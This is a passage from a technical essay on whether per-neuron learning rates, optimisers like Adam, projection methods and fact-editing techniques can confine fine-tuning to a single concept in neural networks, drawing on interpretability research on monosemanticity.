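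Concepts differ in frequency as much as words do. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues studied this in sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries, where each feature has its own decoder weights (*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, 2026). For 10,000 features whose frequency is inversely proportional to their rank, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 10,000 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. With Adam's scaling, held fixed to simplify the analysis, the ratio is still at least 100. Dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight affects the model's predicted probabilities, gives every feature the same rate under idealised conditions. An optimiser can therefore equalise learning across concepts when each concept has its own weights.

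### Adam under noise and drift

Drift calls for a higher learning rate and noise for a lower one, but both make gradients larger, so an optimiser can't use v alone to distinguish them.

In the electricity example, if the variance of the change in demand at each step rises from 0.01 to 1, the best rate rises from 0.095 to 0.62. The typical gradient also grows, from 1.05 to at least 1.62, so RMSProp cuts its rate by more than a third when it should raise it. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, observed this behaviour in a simulation of the same kind of problem, where the speed of the drift changed every 50,000 steps.

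Another test used a model with two inputs. The correct weight for the first input was always 0, while the correct weight for the second occasionally flipped between −1 and 1. The best learning rates were 0 for the first weight and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp raised or lowered both rates together because the two inputs varied equally and shared one prediction error, which gave both weights gradients of similar size. In two of three runs, RMSProp's rates ended further from the best pair than they had started. Adam behaved similarly.

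Adam's momentum also delays its response to a change in the gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and then the target jumps and the gradient becomes −1. With β₁ = 0.9, the running average of the gradient, m, is 2 × 0.9^k − 1 after k more steps. It stays positive for six steps, so the weight keeps moving the wrong way during them. In exchange, averaging reduces the variance of independent gradient noise in m by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 19.

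In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) derived upper bounds on Adam's error when the target moves. Besides the starting error, which dies away, the bound has a drift term, a noise term that shrinks as β₁ rises, a term for stale gradients that grows with β₁², and a term for fluctuations in v that shrinks as β₂ rises. The bound for plain gradient descent lacks the last two terms. Adam's bound can therefore be lower than gradient descent's when noise dominates and higher when drift does. A higher upper bound doesn't prove a higher error, but their simulations showed the same pattern on four small problems, including linear regression and a small neural network. Gradient descent did better with high drift and low noise, and Adam did better with low drift and high noise.

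A stale v can also make steps too long. If a weight's gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then jump to 1, m catches up within a few dozen steps while v takes thousands. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the step size grows to more than six times η about a dozen steps after the jump. This could easily happen at the start of fine-tuning if the developer keeps the averages from earlier training. Sahu and colleagues' analysis suggests that a larger ε limits the effect by keeping the divisor from becoming tiny, though it may slow adaptation.

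### Setting a chosen rate under Adam

A developer can't make the French neuron's weights learn ten times faster by multiplying their gradients by ten before passing them to Adam. Both m and √v become ten times larger, so their ratio, and therefore the update, stays the same apart from the small effect of ε.

If the developer introduces the multiplier partway through training, it will seem to work for a while, so a short test could be misleading. For a steady gradient and β₂ = 0.999, updates are about five times their original size after 20 steps, but only 1.25 times after 1,000.

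The multiplier k has to come after the normalisation:

w_i ← w_i − k_i·η·m̂_i / (√v̂_i + ε)

Common software lets developers set a separate learning rate η for each group of weights. But a group usually consists of whole matrices, and a neuron's incoming weights are just one row or column of a matrix, so targeting a single neuron requires code that scales individual entries of the update.

Masking a weight's gradient by setting it to zero stops new information from reaching the weight, but the running average m still contains old gradients. With β₁ = 0.9, these can move the weight by as much as nine more ordinary steps. The running average of squared gradients, v, also decays while the mask is on. With β₂ = 0.999, √v halves after about 1,400 steps, so the weight may take unusually large steps if a developer later removes the mask.

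Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step, also changes masked weights. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, first multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a masked weight loses about 9.5% of its value over 10,000 steps. The same happens to the embedding row of a word that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

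Older versions of Adam add the decay to the gradient instead, which can shrink a masked weight much faster. If the decay is added after the mask has set the gradient to zero, Adam normalises the decay as if it were the gradient, so the weight moves towards zero by nearly η per step, however small λ is. At η = 0.0001, a weight of 0.5 could lose most of its value in about 5,000 steps.

A developer can freeze weights completely by masking the whole update, including momentum and weight decay, or by copying the old values back after every step. They can easily check that this worked by comparing the weights before and after training.

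### Learning the rates from prediction error

In 1992 Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), that adjusts each rate according to whether a different rate would have reduced the error. It applies to a linear model, which predicts the sum of w_i·x_i over its inputs. Let δ be the target minus the prediction. At each step, IDBD computes

b_i ← b_i + γ·δ·x_i·h_i

η_i = exp(b_i)

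w_i ← w_i + η_i·δ·x_i

h_i ← h_i·max(0, 1 − η_i·x_i²) + η_i·δ·x_i

The sign of δ·x_i gives the direction in which the current example pushes the weight, and h_i is a fading record of the weight's recent updates. If δ·x_i and h_i have the same sign, the weight is still moving the same way, so larger steps would have made the same progress sooner, and the learning rate rises. If they have opposite signs, the weight has overshot or followed noise, and the rate falls. The constant γ sets how quickly the learning rates change.

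Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a problem with 20 inputs. Fifteen had a correct weight of zero, and the other five had weights of 1 or −1, one of which changed sign every 20 steps. IDBD did as well as gradient descent with the best fixed rates from the start, while Adam did slightly worse than gradient descent with a single rate. On the same problem, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, measured a mean squared error of 3.63 with a single tuned rate and 1.49 with IDBD. The example of two concepts changing at different speeds predicted this gain, and IDBD achieved it without anyone specifying which weights were changing.

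Ramesh and colleagues' own method, FADE, learns a separate decay rate λ_i for each weight in much the same way:

w_i ← (1 − λ_i)·w_i + η·δ·x_i

Past examples then influence a weight for about 1/λ_i steps. On the 20-input problem, λ_i settled near 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs and 0.02 for the relevant ones. Combining FADE with IDBD lowered the error further, to 1.25.

FADE was also tested on the last layer of a small neural network with 20 outputs, where some targets changed quickly, some slowly and some never. It gave the fast-changing outputs the highest decay and the stable ones the lowest, and its error was about half of AdamW's. A second test, on images of handwritten characters whose labels changed every 2,500 steps, gives less support to setting a separate rate for each weight. FADE reached 80.7% accuracy, but a well-chosen fixed decay on the last layer alone reached 80.1%, so nearly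 all of the benefit came from treating that layer differently from the others.

These methods are still hard to use in large networks. Ramesh and colleagues restricted FADE to the last layer because their derivation assumes a linear model. IDBD is also very sensitive to γ. When Degris and colleagues increased the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best γ changed by five orders of magnitude. *MetaOptimize* (2024) extends the approach to other optimisers and includes IDBD as a special case, but Degris and colleagues still consider learning the rates in deep networks an open problem.

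### Protecting weights that matter to old tasks

Elastic weight consolidation is the penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to preserve a network's ability to read shuffled digits. After training on the old task, they recorded each weight's value w*_i and its importance F_i, and then trained on the new task with

w_i ← w_i − η·[g_i + c·F_i·(w_i − w*_i)]

where c sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information on the old task, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to an output. It is large if a small change in the weight would change the old predictions a lot.

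The penalty limits how far a weight moves, whereas a low learning rate only slows it down. Suppose a weight starts at w* = 0, the new task pulls it towards 1 with a curvature of 1, and c·F is 9. Under the penalty, the weight settles at 0.1. With a tenth of the usual learning rate and no penalty, it takes longer but eventually reaches 1. The penalty also has no effect on the first step, because the weight is still at w*.

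Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on ten Atari games, switching between them. With the penalty, it learned to play several of the games, but its total score stayed below that of ten separate networks. They then tested whether F identified the important weights by adding random noise to the weights of a trained network. Noise in the weights that were irrelevant according to F should have been harmless, but it lowered the score, so F was an incomplete measure of importance.

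F and Adam's v both average squared gradients, but over different data. In fine-tuning, v is computed from the new examples. A weight that matters a lot to an old ability may get tiny gradients from those examples, and Adam then enlarges that weight's steps. This is why *A Deafening Silence* could reduce forgetting just by shrinking the steps of such weights.

None of these quantities identifies a concept. Adam gives two equally common words similar rates even if one is a president's name and the other is a preposition. IDBD could separate a changing fact from a stable one, but only if they depend on different weights. It could not separate two facts that change equally often. Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights the old task used, including any that store the name of a president who has since left office. A developer could compute F on French text alone to find the weights that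 matter to French, but many of those weights may matter just as much to Spanish.

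## When does changing a neuron's learning rate affect only one concept?

Suppose a developer raises the learning rate of a neuron that fires only on French text. To predict whether this will affect only how the model handles French, they need to know which examples produce gradients for the neuron's weights and what else depends on those weights.

### A neuron that responds to one concept

The simplest case is a ReLU neuron, which outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let x be the layer's input, w the neuron's incoming weights, c its bias and v its outgoing weights. The neuron computes

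z = w·x + c

h = max(0, z)

and adds h·v to the layer's output. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the chain rule gives

gradient for v = h·δ

gradient for w = (v·δ)·x if z > 0, and 0 otherwise

When the neuron is silent, both gradients are zero, as is the bias gradient. Under plain gradient descent, an English example that leaves the French neuron silent cannot change any of its weights, however high their learning rate.

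A strictly monosemantic neuron learns only from examples of its own concept, even when the whole network has one learning rate. If 5 passages in a mini-batch of 500 are French, the other 495 contribute nothing to a French-only neuron's gradient. Multiplying the neuron's rate by ten makes it learn faster from the same five passages, but no more selectively. Masking its gradient during training on English would be pointless, because its weights wouldn't move anyway.

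A higher local rate still makes the network learn French faster but with more noise. However, the developer can now choose the rate that suits French, without compromising to suit the names of office-holders.

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, tested how well not firing protects a neuron from change. In their network, only the 10 most active neurons in a layer fire for any one image. They trained it on ten classes of photographs, two at a time, then tested it on all ten. With 10,000 neurons, it scored 71%, against 21% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same size. Sparse firing also needed normalised weights to work. Without normalisation, the accuracy of a 1,000-neuron version fell from 63% to 20%, because a few neurons with large weights fired on every task.

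The optimiser mattered just as much. The 63% was for plain gradient descent. Momentum reduced it to 54%, Adam to 23% and RMSProp to 20%, the score of a network that remembers only the last two classes. Bricken and colleagues attribute these drops to out-of-date averages, which keep changing neurons after they stop firing and cause oversized steps when they fire again.

Many language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons are never completely off. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies the neuron's input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope is about 1.09 at z = 2 and −0.09 at z = −2. Other things being equal, an English example that leaves the neuron at −2 changes its incoming weights about 8% as much as a French example that takes it to 2. If English examples outnumber French ones by 99 to 1, their combined effect could be nearly eight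 times the French effect if they all change the weights in the same direction, and about 0.8 times if the directions are random. The English effect is much smaller if those examples usually leave the neuron further below zero. At z = −4 the slope is only −0.0005, so even 99 examples changing the weights in the same direction would have about 5% of the effect of the French one.

Adam makes these small gradients more harmful when the fine-tuning data contains no French, because it enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are always tiny. With β₁ = 0.9, purely random gradients then move each weight by about 0.23η per step, regardless of their size, as long as they are well above Adam's constant ε. A mask can therefore be useful for a GELU neuron under Adam even when it would be pointless for a ReLU neuron under plain gradient descent.

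### Concepts that share weights

Suppose a network needs one number, a, for one concept and another, b, for a second concept, and stores them in two weights as

w₁ = (a + b)/√2

w₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can recover a as (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b as (w₁ − w₂)/√2, so the network has lost nothing by mixing them. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b. The gradient for w₁ is then (g_a + g_b)/√2 and the gradient for w₂ is (g_a − g_b)/√2. If w₁ has learning rate η₁ and w₂ has η₂, one step changes the two concepts by

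change in a = −½(η₁ + η₂)·g_a − ½(η₁ − η₂)·g_b

change in b = −½(η₁ + η₂)·g_b − ½(η₁ − η₂)·g_a

Both concepts learn at the average of the two rates, so no choice of η₁ and η₂ makes a learn faster than b. Each concept also moves in response to the other's gradient (cross-talk), at half the difference between the rates. With η₁ = 0.1 and η₂ = 0.01, both concepts learn at 0.055 and the cross-talk is 0.045. The cross-talk disappears only when the rates are equal, so here the local learning rates cause interference that ordinary training would have avoided.

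If the training data moves a from 0 to 1 and contains nothing about b, b moves from 0 to 0.82 by the time a reaches 1. Adding examples that hold b at 0 helps only gradually. With a squared-error loss on each concept, b still rises to about 0.35 over the first 25 steps, then starts to fall. After 20 steps a has reached only 0.53, compared with 0.88 if both rates were 0.1.

Less mixing than this can also cause trouble. The table shows what happens when the direction for a is at various angles to the w₁ axis and the direction for b is perpendicular to the direction for a.

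| Angle between a and w₁ | Rate for a | Rate for b | Cross-talk | Change in b while a changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.097 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| 30° | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.82 |

At 10°, the two concepts have almost exactly the learning rates the developer wanted, but concept b responds more strongly to concept a's gradient than to its own.

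For any number of weights, let each column of a matrix U be the direction that represents one concept, and let D be a diagonal matrix of the weights' learning rates. One step then changes the concepts by

−(UᵀDU)·g

where g lists the gradients for the concepts. Each diagonal entry of UᵀDU is one concept's own learning rate, which is an average of the weights' rates weighted by the square of the concept's share in each weight. The other entries are cross-talk. If there are as many concepts as weights and their directions are perpendicular, the cross-talk is zero only when each concept lies entirely on weights that have the same rate. Two concepts can therefore have different rates without cross-talk only if they have no weights in common.

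Choosing which weights to train can sometimes come close to separating broad kinds of learning, such as learning a format and learning facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. When they trained every weight, the model learned 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set ended at 78%. When they trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model still learned the question-and-answer format and kept 93% accuracy on those known facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. Training only these layers could not separate one fact from another.

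In superposition, the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular, so there is cross-talk even when every weight has the same rate. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, an update to one concept changes each of its neighbours by 0.31 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues derive a similar rule for facts, treating the model as a memory that looks up an answer from an internal representation of the subject, called a key. Teaching it that an invented town, Bergadena, is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

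learning rate × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan

Lowering the learning rate reduces this side effect, but it reduces the intended change by the same factor.

To test the role of overlap, researchers taught the model 10,000 invented places at a time, with names that resembled real ones to different degrees. They measured similarity before fine-tuning, as the average cosine between the model's representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

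| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined from real place names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented facts, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names but stayed at 4 points or less for random identifiers. This is strong evidence that overlap matters more than the number of new facts, although the theory predicts only the order of the results, not their size.

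Protecting individual weights didn't help much. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods that limit changes in weights, including elastic weight consolidation, and none ended with more than 84% accuracy on the known facts. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities left accuracy at 91%. The comparison is a little unfair to elastic weight consolidation, because the researchers had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts instead of the original training data.

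### Setting a rate for each direction

A developer who knows the directions for a and b can still give them different rates. The method is to rotate the gradient into the concepts' directions, scale each part separately, and rotate the result back. For a rate of 0.1 on a and 0.01 on b, this gives

change in w₁ = −(0.055·g₁ + 0.045·g₂)

change in w₂ = −(0.045·g₁ + 0.055·g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two weights. Each weight's update now depends partly on the other weight's gradient, which a local learning rate cannot achieve.

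Setting a direction's rate to zero amounts to subtracting that direction from the update, which is called projection. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, used this to protect old tasks. In a layer that computes Wx, the gradient from one example is δxᵀ, so each row of it is a multiple of the input x. This means that the inputs a layer received during the old task reveal which directions the task depends on. After training on the old task, they run a sample of its examples through the network, collect the inputs to each layer, and find a small set of perpendicular directions, M, that captures most of the variation in them. When training on the next task, they replace each gradient G with

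G − G·M·Mᵀ

If an input x is a combination of the directions in M, then M·Mᵀ·x equals x, so the new update multiplied by x is zero. The layer's output for that input therefore stays the same, however training on the new task changes the weights.

A gradient mask is the special case of projection in which the directions are single neurons. If old examples never activate the French neuron, their inputs to the next matrix have a zero in that position, so projection lets the neuron's outgoing weights change. If the old examples also activate every other neuron in enough different combinations, projection freezes those neurons' outgoing weights. Projection also works when no neuron is specific to one concept, as long as the concept's direction is distinct.

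*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) applied the idea to editing facts in language models. It treats the outgoing weights of a layer's neurons, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations on a phrase such as "The latest Olympic Game was held in" form a key k, and Wk is the value that leads to the answer. To change some facts, the method first computes the values V₁ that would give the new answers for their keys K₁. It then looks for a change Δ that makes (W + Δ)K₁ close to V₁ without changing the values for other keys.

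To represent what should stay the same, Fang and colleagues collect the keys K₀ for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They compute the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ and keep only its eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, which are directions that the preserved keys hardly use. If Û has these eigenvectors as its columns, then P = ÛÛᵀ projects onto them, and ΔP·K₀ is approximately zero. The method finds the Δ that minimises

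‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP·K_p‖²

The first term makes the new facts correct, the second keeps the change small, and the third preserves the facts stored by earlier edits, whose keys are K_p. This minimization problem has an exact solution, so the final edit to W needs no gradient steps or learning rate.

Projection makes it harder to learn from new inputs that resemble protected ones. If a new input has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a protected one, projection removes 64% of the update's effect on the new input. At 0.95, it removes 90%. The layer learns nothing from an input that lies entirely within the protected directions. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that each additional task leaves less room for learning the next.

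Projection methods struggle most when old and new tasks have similar inputs, and they also prevent new training from improving the old tasks.

How well the protection works depends on the list of what to protect. AlphaEdit's list of 100,000 facts is a small sample of what a model knows, and its threshold of 0.01 allows small changes even to those facts. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) protects enough directions to cover 95% of the old gradients' squared size, which leaves the other 5% unprotected. A developer who wants to update the names of office-holders has to leave them off the list, along with anything whose keys are very similar.

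Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that a model may run out of room for edits. After 2,000 edits, four models preferred the new answer to the old one in at least 97% of cases. After 5,000, the figure was about 49%, no better than chance. However, GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if it had run out of room. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out an error in the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2, possibly because Gemma-2 rescales the layer's output after the edited weights, while the method assumes that the edit passes through unchanged.

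Adam can undo a projection applied before it. In the two-weight example, protecting b leaves equal gradients for w₁ and w₂. If Adam then divides w₂'s gradient by twice as much as w₁'s, b moves a third as far as a. The developer therefore has to project the final update, as with a mask.

### Adam's dependence on the choice of weights

Adam gives each weight its own rate, so UᵀDU applies to ordinary training too. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested how much this matters. At every step, they applied a random rotation to the gradient, computed Adam's update from the result, and rotated the update back. This changed only the directions to which Adam assigned separate rates, not the network or its loss function. Plain gradient descent would follow the same path with or without the rotation.

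Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and of a small image transformer by 96%, but made little difference to ResNet-50, an older type of image network. The rotation also made Adam's learning rates more alike, as expected, since each new direction mixes many weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that GPT-2 trained significantly worse when Adam worked on rotated weights.

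Narrower rotations did less harm. Rotations that mixed only weights entering the same neuron did not significantly slow training in any of the networks, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Adam apparently gains little from giving those weights separate learning rates, so sharing one rate among them may be reasonable. But neurons are not the best possible units. When Maes and colleagues chose the rotation from the main directions in each layer's gradient, GPT-2 trained faster than without any rotation.

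In some parts of a transformer, individual dimensions have no meaning. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, the query and key weights, and only their product affects the result, so rotating both in the same way changes the weights but not what the model computes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Raising the learning rate of one query dimension would therefore target an arbitrary direction, because the same dimension could represent something else in an equivalent model.

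Adam may also make some individual dimensions stand out from the others. Transformers often develop a few dimensions with extremely large activations. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), computing Adam's averages in a rotated basis nearly eliminated these outliers. An optimiser with a separate rate for each weight can therefore influence which directions a network uses, as well as how fast it learns.

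### Overlap and separate storage in earlier research

Connectionist researchers, who model the mind with neural networks, have worked on the same problem. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argued that overlap between representations directly causes catastrophic forgetting. To measure the overlap between two examples, he took the smaller of each hidden neuron's two activations and averaged these values across the layer. If the activations are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 for one example and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 for the other, the smaller values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so the overlap is 0.3. For ReLU neurons, an overlap of zero means that no neuron's weights get gradients from both examples.

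French reduced overlap by training the network to make its most active hidden neurons slightly more active and the rest less active. This reduces forgetting, but it also makes the network less able to apply what it learns about one thing to similar things, because that depends on overlap.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids this conflict by having two learning systems. The hippocampus learns individual events quickly and stores them as sparse patterns with little overlap. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many events have in common. The hippocampus replays memories to the neocortex so that new learning mixes with old. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) calls this a well-supported model of human learning. The fast and slow learning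 rates in the proposal apply to separate sets of connections, which UᵀDU also requires for different rates without cross-talk.

Researchers later disputed whether single neurons represent single things. Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that highly selective neurons in the brain are evidence for localist codes, in which each word, face or object has one or more dedicated neurons. In a distributed code, each object is represented by a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that Bowers had confused which neurons become active for an object with which connections store the knowledge of it.

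One example is a model of reading with one unit for each word. Removing the unit for "time" removes that word from the model's vocabulary, so its knowledge of words is localist. Yet the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue". This matters for learning rates because, if the model were trained by gradient descent, examples of "blur" would also change the outgoing weights of the "blue" unit, even though those weights store knowledge of only one word.

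Plaut and McClelland also expect the type of code to depend on the task. Networks tend to learn denser patterns, which help them generalise, when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser patterns, which reduce interference, when the links are arbitrary, as between a face and a name. If language models do the same, targeting the names of office-holders with a local learning rate would be more likely to work than targeting the rules of French grammar.

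### Four conditions

Changing neurons' learning rates affects only one concept if the developer can identify neurons that represent all of that concept and nothing else, and that keep representing it during training.

**The neurons encode only that concept.** This must be true in the fine-tuning data and in everything the model is later used for. For example, a neuron might fire on both French text and pictures of cars. If the fine-tuning data is entirely French, only French examples update the neuron, but the update also changes how the model handles cars. A higher learning rate makes this side effect larger.

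**The neurons hold all of the concept.** Suppose the chosen weights account for 80% of a concept, measured by squared share. Multiplying their learning rate by ten makes the concept learn 8.2 times as fast, which may be good enough. But masking those weights to protect the concept only slows its change, because it still changes through the other weights at 20% of its usual rate. At η = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the concept takes about 34 steps instead of 7 to move halfway to a new value.

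**The neurons keep representing the concept during training.** A neuron's meaning depends on its inputs, which change whenever earlier layers do. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far a middle layer's representations of real places moved during fine-tuning on data that never included those places. The representations moved by about 5%, measured by cosine, as the model learned the question format, and by about 11% once it had also learned invented places with similar names. Bricken and colleagues kept the earlier layers of their network frozen. When they trained all the layers together, many neurons died and the network failed to retain old classes. Raising the learning rate on a neuron's incoming weights makes its meaning more likely to change, so a developer could raise the rate on the outgoing weights alone and check at intervals what activates the neuron.

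**The developer can identify the neurons.** Finding a neuron that fires on French is easier than showing that it fires on nothing else. Plaut and McClelland point out that proving a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on all possible things. If a neuron doesn't fire on any of 10,000 randomly chosen passages that contain no French, then at 95% confidence it could still fire on up to 0.03% of such passages, or 300,000 in a billion. If the fine-tuning data contains many passages like those 300,000, a high learning rate will train the neuron on something the developer never saw it respond to.

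## How monosemantic are trained networks?

Most neurons in ordinary language models seem to respond to more than one concept, though the measured share depends on the test. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, examined Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the units on these lists were on all four. For 14 topics from an encyclopedia, about 9% were on all 14 lists. A unit that is highly active on nearly all text would appear on every list, so these figures may overstate how much the concepts overlap. The units are individual numbers in the hidden state, a vector that every layer reads and adds to, rather than neurons of the kind described so far. The weights that affect one unit are therefore spread over the whole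 model.

The share also varies with depth. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports, based on experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, that early layers tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features. A developer who wants a neuron like the French one should probably start looking in the middle layers.

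Networks can mix concepts even when they have more neurons than features. The survey describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights make some features share a neuron in such networks. For example, if 512 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,024 neurons at the start, about 39% of them would share a neuron with another feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that training can settle into this kind of sharing even when the task doesn't require it.

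Some concepts cannot be represented by a single neuron. A ReLU neuron fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in its input space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such neuron can separate a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can divide all its examples from all others. For example, a cluster of points might have other clusters to its north, south, east and west. Four neurons can pick out the middle cluster, because it is the only one on which all four fire. But each of those neurons also fires on three of the neighbours, so raising their learning rates would affect every neighbour too.

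### A toy network where the learning rate shaped the encoding

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, small networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate.

The experiment uses 512 synthetic features. In each example, a feature is absent with probability 63/64 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight are present at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers. The network passes those numbers through 1,024 ReLU neurons and is trained to output the original 512 values, with squared error as the loss.

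The researchers had made the features themselves, so they could present them one at a time and check whether each neuron's ratio of strongest to total response passed their 0.999 threshold.

Networks trained at higher learning rates had more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons fired on a large share of the features. Every batch contained new examples, so memorisation does not explain the equal losses.

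The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out interference from other features. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in magnitude. If a neuron is tuned to one feature and eight others are present, their combined effect on it is typically about 0.2, compared with 1 for its own feature at full strength. A negative bias keeps the neuron from activating at that level. In one network, these neurons began to activate when their feature reached about 0.4. When features were a quarter as common, which weakened interference, the threshold was about 0.3.

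Starting the biases at about −1 also made networks highly monosemantic, even at very low learning rates, with about the same loss. The biases were so low at first that no neuron fired and no weight got a gradient from the loss. A slow decay then moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire.

This experiment used one learning rate for the whole network from the start of training, before any neuron had a meaning. Targeting a concept would involve changing the rate only for neurons that already have a meaning. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that raising the French neuron's rate would make it respond more purely to French. The researchers also suspected that no path of equal loss connects the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. If so, changing the rate later may not turn one into the other.

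They did not explain why high rates favour monosemantic solutions. High rates rule out sharply curved minima, and the polysemantic solutions may be more sharply curved, but this is speculation.

The more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others with 256 to 512 neurons, which is no more than the number of features, and slightly better with more than 512. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at a time, twice the number of inputs. On a harder task that involved computing absolute values, more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but producing them reliably required either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases, in addition to a negative starting bias.

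Even the most monosemantic networks had about 65 neurons that fired on most features. Together, these neurons added between 0.09 and 0.16 to a feature's output for each unit of its input. Freezing a feature's own neuron would therefore leave roughly a tenth of its output free to change through these shared neurons.

Nobody seems to have repeated the learning-rate experiment in a language model. The result might differ there, because language models train on a different loss.

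### Why Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders

Before they published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, Anthropic's researchers tried to train language models without superposition by forcing activations to be sparse. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain this with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when it fires and otherwise gives each of the other three tokens a probability of one third. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always narrows the choice to two tokens. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the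 correct token. The table compares it with squared error on the predicted probabilities.

| The neuron fires on | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower for the polysemantic neuron than for the monosemantic one, while squared error is the same for both. The toy networks with 503 cleanly separated features were trained on squared error, so their loss did not push them toward polysemanticity in this way.

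The example has one neuron for four features, so it does not show that features would still share neurons if neurons were plentiful. Anthropic's researchers argue that the example applies more widely, because in a network with only one active neuron at a time, the same choice arises whenever that neuron fires. They concluded that changes in architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, which does not rule out partial success.

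They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are trained on squared error after the language model is finished. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The one they studied in detail had 4,096 features, which were easier to interpret than the model's neurons.

### An SAE feature has no learning rate

Even if an SAE finds a feature that activates only on French text, that feature has no weights of its own in the model, so it has no learning rate to change. Its direction might include contributions from dozens of neurons, each of which also contributes to other features.

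The closest substitute is to give the direction its own rate, as projection methods do. Let d be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let G be the gradient for the matrix that reads the neurons' activations. Replacing G with

G + (k − 1)·G·d·dᵀ

makes the matrix's response to d change k times as fast. However, if another feature has direction e, the response to e also changes by an extra

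(k − 1)·(d·e)·G·d

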